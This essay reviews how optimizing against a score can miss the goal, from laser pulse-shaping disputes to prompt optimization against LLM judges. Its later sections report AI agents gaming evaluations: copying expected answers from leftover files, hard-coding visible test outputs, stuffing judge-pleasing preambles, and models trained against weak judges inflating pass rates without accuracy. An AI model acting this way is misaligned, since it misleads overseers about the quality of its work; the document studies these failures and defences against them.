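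Lozovoy and colleagues attribute control of the fragments to pulse duration, "not peak intensity", although Brif and colleagues summarize the work as a claim that intensity controls them. Phase shaping alone can't separate duration from intensity, because doubling a pulse's length also halves its intensity. So the group raised the pulse energy from 25 to 170 microjoules and, in another test, made the focus ten times as wide. The fragment ratios stayed the same both times. In their explanation, the start of the pulse ionizes the molecule and the rest breaks up the ion, so a longer pulse leaves smaller pieces.

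One small fragment of nitrotoluene, NO₂⁺, was an exception because its yield did not depend only on pulse duration. A strong colour sweep in one direction nearly doubled its relative yield compared with a transform-limited pulse, while sweeps in the other direction lowered it, even though equal sweeps in opposite directions stretch a pulse by the same amount. Lozovoy and colleagues accept this as coherent control of a process that begins with a doubly charged molecule, but NO₂⁺ made up less than 1% of the ions.

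Levis objected that the survey used light above the *saturation threshold*, the intensity at which the pulse ionizes nearly every molecule at the centre of the focus. Brif and colleagues, one of whom is Rabitz, agree and argue that the coherent processes behind selective control occur below this threshold. Lozovoy and colleagues accept the other objection, that a preset list of pulses may miss the best one, and admit that no finite experiment can rule out a special pulse.

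The saturation objection applies to most of the survey. Nitrotoluene's threshold is about 10¹⁴ W/cm², and many of the tests used intensities of 10¹⁵ or more. Lozovoy and colleagues also compared a sweep in colour with a wavy phase pattern at lower intensities. At the threshold, neither had much effect on the fragments, and at very low intensity noise hid any change. These results don't support Levis's view, but they are a weak test of it because they cover only two families of pulses and the signal was noisy. The survey is strong evidence about intense pulses but leaves the question largely open for weaker ones.

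Both camps can cite an experiment in which Robert Jones and colleagues used a closed loop to break up molecules of eight sulfur atoms. Brif and colleagues point out that the optimized pulses did dramatically better than transform-limited ones. Lozovoy and colleagues point out that longer pulses gave smaller fragments, with or without the learning algorithm. Both statements can be true, because if the goal only requires a longer pulse, a plain stretched pulse would be a fairer comparison than a transform-limited one. As with acetone and trifluoroacetone, the fragment ratios were suitable scores, and the dispute is about why they changed.

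### The toluene peak

The acetophenone result raises a more basic doubt, because the ions Levis and colleagues counted may not have come from acetophenone. To become toluene, the molecule would have to lose the carbon monoxide unit in its middle and join its two ends. The evidence for this reaction was a peak at mass 92, the mass of toluene. The search increased that peak fourfold relative to the peak of another ion.

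Dantus's laboratory tried to reproduce the peak and failed. Zhu, Gunaratne and colleagues (2009), in *Comment on "Closing the Loop on Bond Selective Chemistry"*, first examined a spectrum that Levis's group had published in 2003. They concluded that its horizontal axis, labelled as mass, actually showed flight time. Mass is proportional to the square of flight time, so the mistake moves most peaks to the wrong place. If mass 105 is in the right position, an ion of mass 77 appears at about

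105 × √(77/105) ≈ 90,

close to the supposed toluene peak at 92. Mass 77 belongs to an ordinary fragment of acetophenone, its carbon ring. With this correction, every line in the published spectrum matched one in their own, although they needed pulses of 600 fs instead of the stated 60 fs to get similar peak heights.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that toluene contamination produced the peak at mass 92 in the original 2001 spectrum. A mislabelled axis doesn't explain that peak, because the spectrum's main peaks were in the right places. The spectrum also contains peaks characteristic of acetone and trifluoroacetone, the samples described just before acetophenone in the original articles. If traces of those two had stayed in the vacuum chamber, toluene from an earlier experiment or from cleaning could have stayed there too. When Zhu and colleagues added 2.5% toluene to their own acetophenone,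 a peak of the reported size appeared.

Toluene contamination could also account for the fourfold increase. These pulses barely break up toluene, but they do break up the large fragments of acetophenone, so a pulse that destroys more of those fragments raises the ratio of toluene to fragments without making any toluene. The improvement in the algorithm's score would still be real and repeatable.

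The saturation objection has less force here, because Zhu and colleagues tested acetophenone both below and above its threshold of about 10¹⁴ W/cm², and the original peak had appeared even with transform-limited pulses. Levis told them that his pulses may have been as long as 200 fs, and that toluene had appeared when the focus lay 1 cm beyond the opening through which ions left for the detector. They tried pulses from 35 fs to over a picosecond and moved the focus, but the toluene peak at mass 92 never appeared. They also point to a correctly labelled spectrum, from a 2004 paper that Levis co-authored, that has no toluene peak.

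A failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove contamination, and the critics belonged to a rival laboratory. A more direct test would replace the three hydrogen atoms in acetophenone's methyl group with heavy hydrogen. Toluene made from this molecule would have a mass of 95, while toluene left in the chamber would have a mass of 92. According to Zhu and colleagues, Levis and colleagues alluded to such experiments but had not published the data in a peer-reviewed journal. Brif and colleagues still describe the control as highly selective. On the published evidence, though, the score was probably wrong, because it counted ions from toluene already in the chamber as a product of the pulse.

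### What the second-harmonic signal can rule out

Several years before the Dantus survey, Gerber's group found a different result in the second-harmonic test on CpFe(CO)₂Cl described earlier. The yield of whole ionized molecules followed the second harmonic, so intensity probably explained it, but the fragment ratio did not correlate with the second harmonic.

A missing correlation is weak evidence on its own, because the correlation could be zero even if intensity alone determined the ratio, for example if the ratio were highest at medium intensity and lower on both sides. Brif and colleagues report stronger evidence from the same experiment, in which pulses with equal second-harmonic signals gave widely different fragment ratios. If those differences are larger than the noise, the signal alone can't determine the ratio. The almost twofold spread in the nitrotoluene test shows why that condition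 matters.

The second harmonic is also only one measure of intensity. Reactions that need three photons depend on the cube of the intensity, and two pulses can agree on the square but not on the cube:

| Pulse | Energy | Sum of intensity² over time | Sum of intensity³ over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity 2 for 2 units of time | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Intensity 4 for 1/3 unit, then 1 for 8/3 units | 4 | 8 | 24 |

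Both pulses produce the same second-harmonic signal, but the rate of a three-photon process would be 50% higher with the second pulse. Differences in intensity could therefore still explain why fragment ratios vary among pulses with equal second-harmonic signals.

Brif and colleagues conclude that the winning pulse has to guide the molecule's complicated motion towards the desired breakup. They may be right, but the test rules out only the simplest alternative, that the second harmonic alone explains the fragment ratio in CpFe(CO)₂Cl. The score for that ratio was right, and the explanation by guided motion needs further evidence.

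The choice of molecule may not explain why the two laboratories disagree. The 16 compounds in the Dantus survey included a manganese compound which, like Gerber's iron compound, has a metal atom bound to carbon monoxide groups and a ring of five carbon atoms. The manganese compound followed the single-number rule with the pulse shapes tried on it. The laboratories also used different pulse intensities and different methods. Gerber's used a search, which may reach unusual pulses that Dantus's preset list left out.

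### Retinal and the size of a small effect

Bacteriorhodopsin is a protein that some microbes use to capture the energy of light. It contains retinal, a molecule that twists around one of its double bonds after absorbing a photon. *Implications of short time scale dynamics on long time processes* (El Hage, Brickel and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in the mid-2000s in which Miller and Prokhorenko searched for pulses that raise or lower the yield of twisted molecules, using that yield as the score. Compared with a transform-limited pulse, the best pulse raised the yield by 20% and the worst lowered it by 20%.

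A second laboratory shaped only the phase of each colour and found that, at low pulse energy, the shape didn't affect the yield. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Miller and Prokhorenko had varied the brightness of each colour as well as its phase. At low energy, a molecule rarely absorbs more than one photon, and the number of photons absorbed depends on how bright each colour is, not on when it arrives. Changing the brightness can therefore change the yield by changing how much light the sample absorbs, unless the experimenters correct for this. An effect of phase alone has to come from what the molecule does after the light reaches it.

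According to El Hage and colleagues, Miller's figure for phase shaping alone was 5–7%. This is the figure to compare with the second laboratory's result, and an effect that small could be lost in measurement noise.

Jean-Pierre Wolf's group later repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and pulse shaper, changing only the phase. The yield varied by 6% in total. El Hage and colleagues say that this "fully confirmed" the original findings. Wolf is one of those colleagues, so the group is partly judging its own work, but the size of the effect matches the original result.

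The same experiment complicates the explanation, because the yield for a given phase pattern also depended significantly on the light's intensity. At the lowest energies, the best pulse lasted more than 200 fs and had several peaks, while the worst was a single burst of about 50 fs. El Hage and colleagues suggest that the best pulse is adapted to the vibrations of the excited molecule.

Intensity could produce the same order. The photons in a short burst arrive close together, so a second photon is more likely to hit an excited molecule before it has twisted, and that photon can return the molecule to its original state. El Hage and colleagues cite experiments by other groups that did this deliberately. Their simulation of the related protein rhodopsin reduced the yield in the same way, so it doesn't show that single photons are enough. Repeating the comparison at lower and lower energies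 would help to separate the explanations, because an effect that needs two photons would shrink towards zero, while a single-photon effect would settle at a fixed size.

Brif and colleagues describe related evidence from a simpler molecule, the dye coumarin 6, in a search at energies low enough to exclude ordinary multiphoton effects. The best pulse increased the dye's stimulated emission compared with a transform-limited pulse, and the advantage shrank in more viscous solvents. They infer that the pulse acts through interference, which the surrounding liquid disrupts. This makes a similar mechanism in retinal more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. The retinal score probably measured a real change in yield, because two laboratories found phase effects of the same size, but the cause of that change is still unsettled.

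### Blind focusing

In the disputes so far, experimenters discovered the gap between score and goal afterwards, if at all. For blind focusing, theory can predict when it will open. Osnabrugge and colleagues studied the case introduced earlier, in which a search tries to focus light on one of many fluorescent spots behind a scattering layer but the detector records only their summed signal. If spot *b* receives intensity *I_b*, the score is

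*S* = *I*₁ⁿ + *I*₂ⁿ + … + *I_M*ⁿ,

where *M* is the number of spots, or targets, and *n* depends on the type of fluorescence.

With ordinary fluorescence, *n* = 1, and the score is proportional to the total light. A hundred units of light on one target then score the same as one unit on each of a hundred targets, so the search increases how much light gets through the layer without concentrating it. Forming a focus therefore requires nonlinear feedback. If the signal rises as the square of the intensity (*n* = 2), the single bright target scores 10,000 and the hundred dim ones score only 100 together.

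It isn't always sufficient, because the total light on the targets isn't fixed. A search can also raise the score by making many targets slightly brighter, and with enough targets this pays better than one focus. Let η be the brightness of an existing focus divided by the average brightness of an unoptimized target. For *n* = 2, Osnabrugge and colleagues' theory predicts that one more pass of the search will on average change it to

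η′ = *qN* × η³ / (η³ + 6(*M* − 1)) + 1,

where *N* is the number of segments in the beam and *q*, which was 0.39 in their apparatus, measures how accurately they set the light. The fraction is the focus's share of the influence on the search. Starting from a focus 20 times as bright as average, the formula gives:

| Segments | Targets | Brightness after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 30 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 12 |
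| 208 | 2,400 | 30 |

With 80 segments and 2,400 targets, the search takes light away from a focus that the experimenter already had.

The experiments confirmed this pattern. Osnabrugge and colleagues first focused light on one target, then ran a pass that used only the summed signal. With 80 segments, this pass nearly always brightened the focus when 96 targets contributed to the signal and nearly always dimmed it when 2,400 did. With 208 segments, it could brighten the focus even with 2,400 targets.

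For *n* = 2, the largest number of targets that still allows a focus, on average, is

*M*(max) = (2/81)(*qN*)³ + 1,

which comes to 751 for 80 segments and 13,181 for 208. Doubling the number of segments raises the limit about eightfold, because more segments can make a single focus much brighter while the competing targets stay as they were. If the signal rises as the cube of the intensity, doubling raises it about 32-fold.

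Above the limit, the score is still an accurate sum of the signals, but maximizing it increases the brightness and contrast of the whole speckle pattern instead of producing a focus. Osnabrugge and colleagues note that the limit applies to every method that maximizes the summed signal, including the genetic algorithms common in this field, so a better search algorithm won't help. The experimenter has to control more segments, light fewer targets or use fluorescence that responds to a higher power of the intensity.

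## Prompt search that satisfies the scorer and not the task

In blind focusing, a formula predicts when a rising signal stops producing a focus, but nobody has such a formula for a judge model or a set of test cases. To know whether a higher-scoring prompt does the task better, a developer has to measure performance on the task independently of the scorer.

### The gap between score and goal

With a prompt's expected score *J*(*p*) and the goal *G*(*p*), here the true quality of its replies, both on a scale from 0 to 1, Wahi, in the comparison of optimization methods cited earlier, defines the gap as

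*D*(*p*) = *J*(*p*) − *G*(*p*).

For a search that starts from *p*₀, the difference *D*(*p*) − *D*(*p*₀) is the part of the gap that the search added.

The score may be wrong from the start, as when a lenient judge passes 70% of the starting prompt's replies although only 50% are correct. During the search, the score may rise while quality stays the same or falls. Only a fall in quality can produce the familiar over-optimization curve, in which quality first improves with the score and then declines while the score keeps rising. A search can also widen the gap between score and quality while improving both, for instance if the score rises by 20 points and quality by five.

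If a scorer adds the same constant *c* to every reply's score, then *J*(*p*) = *G*(*p*) + *c* for every prompt, and the highest-scoring prompt is still the best one, although its reported score is wrong. The ranking is also unchanged if the error depends only on the question, because every prompt is tested on the same questions.

A scorer can rank single replies correctly and still favor the worse prompt, because a prompt's score is an average over its replies. Suppose every reply to prompt A has a quality of 0.5, while half the replies to prompt B have a quality of 0.9 and the other half have a quality of 0. A has the higher average quality, 0.50 to 0.45. A scorer that squares the true quality still ranks any two replies correctly, but it gives A an average of 0.25 and B an average of 0.41, so the search picks B.

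Errors that favour particular replies do more damage. Wahi works through a made-up model with five possible replies:

| Reply | Probability | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer is nearly right about the common replies and badly wrong about the two rare ones. *Best-of-n selection* draws *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With these numbers, it gives the following averages:

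| Replies drawn | Score | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A search of ten replies mostly finds reply c, which is good. Larger searches find the rare replies that the scorer overrates.

Researchers first studied this curve closely in reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between replies, and developers use its rating as the score when they train a language model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that the gap between the rating and the true reward grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the symptoms of over-optimization. These results concern training, so they don't establish that a prompt search follows the same curve.

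### A production case from September 2026

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automatic prompt optimization in a working system that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. In the compliance work, an agent flagged faulty clauses and explained each decision, and a judge model compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimizer edited the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve.

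This looks like a clear case of the score rising without progress toward the goal, but the evidence is thin. Wahi gives no figures for precision. A single test set would need at least 65 cases to produce both pass rates, and none of the compliance test sets had more than 19. Part of the increase in the pass rate may therefore come from a change in which cases the judge scored.

In another incident, a fault in the software that imported human decisions marked some unlawful clauses as acceptable. When the agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, the scorer counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the agent agree with the false label but do its job worse.

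A third failure came from error handling. The optimizer was rewriting a judge's instructions so that its ratings of code, from 1 to 5, would match people's. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the judge's output after that, and it entered a 3 for every rating without reporting an error. Because people's ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty prompt as the best one.

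Agents also cheated without any change to their prompts. Some could read files left over from earlier runs and copied the expected answers from them. They passed all 47 cases in one set of contracts, while the same agent without file access passed 68.1%. A badly written test exposed the copying, because its expected answer called an ordinary full stop a fatal violation, which an agent would not have concluded from an honest review.

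Wahi also reports that a judge was tuned on 15 code directories until it agreed with people on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it agreed with the reference ratings on only 51.9%. The drop is mainly due to overfitting, but the source of the ratings also changed. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the other 39. If the judge still agreed on the 12 directories it had matched during tuning, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

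All of this comes from one deployment, with one family of models, small test sets and single runs. It is good evidence that such failures happen in practice, but gives little indication of how often.

### Experiments with an independent check

The problem appears milder in controlled studies of prompt search. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for four models on questions from Swiss law exams. They tuned each prompt on feedback from either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3, then had the other judge score the answers to 2,541 new questions. The other judge's scores rose in all eight pairings of model and tuning judge, by 1.0 to 12.1 points. For three of the four models, DeepSeek-V3 gave higher marks to the prompt tuned on Qwen3-32B's feedback than to the one tuned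 on its own.

That result is hard to explain by the quirks of a single judge, but a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for tidy headings, could explain it. No lawyer checked the answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a similar check, in which judges from other model families re-scored saved replies to ten prompts from each of two optimizers. The better optimizer kept its lead under every judge. These judges had reference answers to compare against, which makes it harder for style alone to raise a score.

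Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, replaced the second judge with fixed programs. Their starting prompt for HotpotQA required the model to answer in a strict data format, cite its sources, stay under a word limit and say when the text held no answer. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then optimized the prompt for correct answers alone. Accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points, which looked like serious damage to an unscored requirement.

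Most of the damage came from a length limit. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, and a cap of 200 tokens cut off 14% to 47% of replies before any answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the cap to 1,024 tokens, the losses in citations disappeared and accuracy reached 55% to 64%. But a formatting problem remained, because 26% to 62% of replies now put reasoning before the data, compared with 3% before optimization, and a program that expects only the data would reject them.

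An optimizer can also learn the scoring rules from its failures. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) ran GEPA on GPT-6 for a financial-analysis task, and the score on new examples rose from 0.704 to 0.891. The final prompt contained a close copy of the scorer's rubric, including a warning that violations would score zero. Yang and Li attribute 0.035 of a total gain of 0.14 to this copying, but the scores they report differ by 0.187, so the split isn't reliable. Copying the rubric into the prompt is sensible where the rubric matches what users want, and a problem only where it doesn't.

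The firmest evidence that a score can rise without better work comes from experiments that changed a model's weights rather than its prompt, using school mathematics problems with known answers. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small Qwen model answered problems without written reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on those judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Training the same model on the known answers instead raised accuracy by about three points and left the judge's pass rate almost unchanged relative to accuracy, so the inflated pass rate came from using the judge as the score.

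Zhou also gives a ceiling on the gap. If a share *G* of answers is correct, and the judge accepts a fraction *h* of correct answers and *f* of wrong ones, then

*D* = *hG* + *f*(1 − *G*) − *G* ≤ 1 − *G*.

The judge's score can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. With 20% accuracy, this gap could reach 0.80, and it did reach 0.74. When the model could reason in writing and started at 84% accuracy, the gap could reach only 0.16, and it reached 0.09. Judge-driven optimization is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

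In Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the judge stayed fixed and the model trained against it. These are the results for the smaller of two models after 150 steps:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
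| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |

Performance on the actual task did not change under the strongest judge and fell under the weaker ones. Training on the correct answers left this model at 32%, so the judges caused the large falls but not the lack of improvement. No version improved at first by more than about four points, which is within measurement error, so quality can collapse without the familiar initial rise.

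Zhou found the same kind of gap with best-of-*n* selection, which doesn't change any weights. The missing experiment is a prompt search scored by a judge and checked against known answers. Elganayni and colleagues used a judge but had no known answers to check against, and Han and Kim, who did have known answers, didn't use a judge.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi's comparison asks whether changing weights, selecting replies or editing prompts carries the greatest risk. All three change how often a model gives each reply. A standard measure of the size of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

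*d* = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*q*₀(*y*)),

where *q*₀(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities of reply *y* before and after. It is zero if nothing changes.

For best-of-*n* selection, Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

with natural logarithms. That is 1.40 for ten replies and 5.91 for a thousand. Training can include a penalty that keeps the divergence small. Limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable guarantee, because a one-line instruction can change nearly every reply and a long addition may change almost none.

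A small divergence limits how much the search can add to the gap. If the scorer's error always lies within a range of width *M*, the gap changes by at most *M*√(*d*/2). But if scores and quality both lie between 0 and 1, *M* can be as large as 2, and the limit for ten replies is then 1.67. The gap always lies between −1 and 1, so this limit rules out very little.

Nor does distance show which method is riskier. Suppose three replies are equally likely and all worthless, and the scorer wrongly gives reply 2 full marks:

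| Probabilities of replies 1, 2 and 3 | Divergence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (start) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The larger change moves away from the scorer's mistake, and the smaller one towards it. The result depends on where the scorer's mistakes are and whether the search can reach them.

If one reply in 1,000 triggers a scorer error that gives it the highest score, the chance of finding such a reply rises from 1% with ten tries to 63% with a thousand, as with rare faults in red-teaming. The bound on divergence rises only about fourfold over the same range. A developer who checked the scorer on 200 ordinary replies would have an 82% chance of never seeing the error. Selection can pick the rare reply only after it has been sampled, whereas a prompt edit or a change in weights can make it common.

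Longer searches seem to expose more such errors. An earlier study in the appendix of *SpecBench* (2026) followed agents that repeatedly revised code to score higher on a quick test. The test score rose without improvement on the real task in 26.4% of runs after ten steps and 57.8% after a hundred.

When a scorer overrates a common reply, even a short search can exploit the mistake. In a second version of Wahi's five-reply example, the scorer gives its top mark to reply a, a worthless reply that already makes up half the output. Selecting the best of ten then lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.001. A restricted family of changes, which Wahi uses as a stand-in for prompt edits, lowers it to 0.04. With the original scorer, the same family ended with an average quality of 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate on the rare bad replies. The stand-in is only a formula, but it is enough to refute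 the idea that prompt search is safe because the changes it can make are more limited.

People can read prompts, so a reviewer can notice a copied answer or a suspicious preamble, which nobody can do by looking at weights. Predicting the effect of an ordinary-looking edit is much harder. In Wahi's production system, six edits passed the automatic text checks and a language model's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Conversely, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that a long, readable prompt for puzzles about liars and truth-tellers had acquired incorrect instructions that improved its performance.

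### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified Goodhart failures by mechanism as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that a symptom, such as a score that rises while quality stays flat, doesn't identify the mechanism by itself.

A regressional failure is a broader form of the winner's curse. The favourable errors may come from a judge's fixed preferences as well as from sampling, so it can occur even with unlimited questions. It can explain part of the fall in agreement on code ratings from 80% to 51.9%, but not the deletion of correct tax rules.

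In an extremal failure, the score and the goal agree over the usual range but diverge outside it. The placeholder prompt is a good example, because the scoring program worked on readable ratings but the edit pushed the judge's output into a range where the scores were meaningless. Wang's weaker judges are a less certain example, since they accepted many wrong answers before training began. Calling their failure extremal would require showing that they were reliable on the model's initial replies.

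The preamble is best described as a causal failure. People who understand a defect tend to use the right technical terms, but adding those terms to every explanation does not produce understanding. The methanol experiment may have failed in the same way, if the light moved between the Stokes peaks without any change in the vibrations. One could test the prompt directly by inserting the same terms into explanations known to be wrong and checking whether the judge passes them.

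A failure is adversarial only if an agent uses the measurement for its own goal. Copying the stored answers comes closest to this. In its written reasoning, one agent identified the expected text and said it would output exactly that string. It is debatable whether an agent told to pass a test has a different goal from its developers, and calling a failure adversarial explains nothing when an optimizer merely keeps high-scoring edits.

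The reversed compliance labels don't fit any of the four well. The score was wrong for those cases before the search began, so the optimizer followed it in the wrong direction.

### Several scorers, smaller edits, hidden tests and repairs

Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Zhou tested a panel of judges from three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. After training, the judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% of those answers, but it accepted 55%, because a convincing error tends to get past every judge. Training directly against a panel didn't solve the problem either. Elganayni and colleagues gained less than one point by tuning on a panel, which could mean that the panel was harder to exploit or that its feedback was less useful.

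Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences in the same training setup. In their coding task, a model could solve the problem or cheat, for example by writing the visible tests' expected outputs into the program. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Programs that cheated | Solved hidden tests |
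|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Penalty on divergence | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Separate auditor that lowers suspicious rewards | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Each defence reduced cheating, but none brought it back to its starting level. The divergence penalty also lost some of the real improvement. The auditor, Beigi and colleagues' own method, did best, but it uses the reward model's internal activations, so a prompt developer who reaches a judge through a paid interface can't copy it.

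For prompts, the nearest equivalent of a divergence penalty is a limit on edits. Wahi's system rejected any revision with more than two changed instructions or one new example, which slows the build-up of memorized cases. The limit can't stop an exploit that fits into one edit, as the preamble probably would. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) told the optimizer to change as little as possible. In one example, this produced a prompt of 302 characters, compared with 4,002 for TextGrad's. The shorter prompt is easier to inspect, but its length isn't evidence that it exploits the scorer less.

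Limits can also block useful changes. Han and Kim tried accepting only prompts that were no worse on any unscored requirement, and on HotpotQA this rejected every optimized candidate. Giving zero to any reply that broke a requirement worked better for GEPA and TextGrad, though their accuracy fell by 6 and 14 points respectively. MIPROv2 made no progress because the starting prompt broke the format rule on over 90% of questions, so nearly every reply scored zero.

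Hidden test cases stop an optimizer from copying answers into a prompt but, like any fresh trials, they can expose a Goodhart failure only if they also come with a different measure of quality. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own programs. The grade that decided which agents survived was separate from the scores the agents worked to improve. Encouragingly, later agents cheated less than earlier ones on a family of programming tasks outside the selection benchmark. The experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline.

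Repairing the scorer addresses the cause, and it worked very well in one setting. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, and that share stayed at zero when this judge supplied the training score. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had made no difference. The repair requires a judge that can solve the problems and answers that either match or don't, so it has no obvious counterpart for essays or advice.

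Other repairs have had smaller effects. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric for Wahi's code judge brought no lasting improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating then raised agreement from 23 of the 54 repositories to 28, three more than with the original rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes fitting a judge's rubric to cases with known true outcomes rather than to another model's opinion.

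Scorers written as ordinary code need repairs too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models evolve programs to maximize a score. One user's search exploited its scorer by creating a new type of list and redefining its "length". The developers had added an agent that reviews each scorer for known weaknesses before a run. The agent caught many common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search, and users had to close each loophole and rerun the search.

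## Checking whether a result is real

A search returns an input whose score may be too high, may have a simpler cause than the experimenter believes, or may not measure the goal. No single check covers all three problems, so it makes sense to start with the easiest.

### Running the winner again

The experimenter can first test the winning input on samples not used in the search. Any luck that helped it during the search won't recur on average, so the new score is free of selection bias. For a pulse, this means using new molecules, preferably on another day. A prompt needs new questions, because repeating the old ones measures only how much the replies vary.

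Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran each of nine models three times on the same 559 chess puzzles, using a one-line prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 11.63% of the puzzles in each run. That score still has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of puzzles, which repeated runs on the same puzzles can't measure.

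The number of new questions needed depends on how often the two prompts give different results. If they differ on 15% of questions, about 470 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Many of the test sets described so far are smaller.

The starting input needs a new run too, because the system may have changed since the search. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked language models to tell real citations from fabricated ones. Between May and September 2026, the share of real citations that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged as fabricated rose from 7.2% to 15.4% with the same prompt. Anyone who compared a new prompt in September with a May baseline would have blamed the new prompt for that increase. Gordon, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Coherent Phase Control of Internal Conversion in Pyrazine*, avoided this problem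 by running a transform-limited pulse immediately before or after each shaped one.

Gordon and colleagues also measured the pulses that left their shaper. One of the algorithm's settings called for a pulse spread over about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but the measured pulses were never longer than 6 picoseconds. A setting like this may work every time on one apparatus and fail on a better one that follows it exactly.

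### A reference that could win

Even when a gain is repeatable, a much simpler input may do just as well. Laser groups usually compare the optimized pulse with a transform-limited pulse of equal energy, which rules out that the optimized pulse did better just by delivering more light. Brif and colleagues describe a search for pulses that open the carbon ring of cyclohexadiene. The best pulses produced about 37% more of the open form than a nearly transform-limited pulse of the same energy.

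A transform-limited pulse is a strong reference only if high intensity helps. In an experiment on stilbene, which can either twist or form a new ring, transform-limited pulses gave the lowest yields of both products because they encouraged competing processes that absorb several photons. Many longer pulses might have given higher yields. A better reference there would be the best pulse from a quick scan of one adjustment, such as a steady sweep in colour, at the same energy. Recording the second harmonic with every trial, as Gerber's group did, also helps show whether intensity alone could explain a gain.

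Brif and colleagues also describe an experiment with a much tougher reference. About 1,000 trapped beryllium ions served as a quantum memory, and a search adjusted the timing of the microwave pulses that protected it from noise. Errors fell to between a fifth and a tenth of those with benchmark pulse sequences designed from models of the noise.

Improvement ratios can mislead if the reference gets worse. *Molecular Vibronic Complexity as a Quantum Resource for Optimal Control* (2026) simulates pulses that create coherence, a fixed phase relation between two electronic states of a molecule. As the molecule's coupling to its surroundings grew stronger, the coherence from the optimized pulse fell by about half, but the coherence from the plain pulse nearly vanished, so the ratio between them became very large. Publishing both values along with their ratio prevents this misunderstanding.

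A fair baseline for an optimized prompt is one written by a competent person who has read the same examples and had the same number of trials on the same validation questions. Lesort and colleagues started every search from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." They explain that they wanted to compare optimizers from a common starting point, not to test whether optimization beats the best handwritten prompt for each model. They also ran the six optimizers with their recommended settings, so the budgets were unequal. The starting instruction leaves room for easy gains. Although the prompt listed every legal move, 9% of the moves from one model, Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, counted as illegal. They note that bad formatting can cause this, so a handwritten sentence about format might recover some of those points.

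Kim and colleagues measured how much wording alone can do. On 150 citations, they replaced their usual prompt for GPT-5.1 with a terse one:

| Prompt for GPT-5.1 | Fabrications caught | Real citations wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 91% | 58% | 67% |
| Terse | 72% | 21% | 75% |

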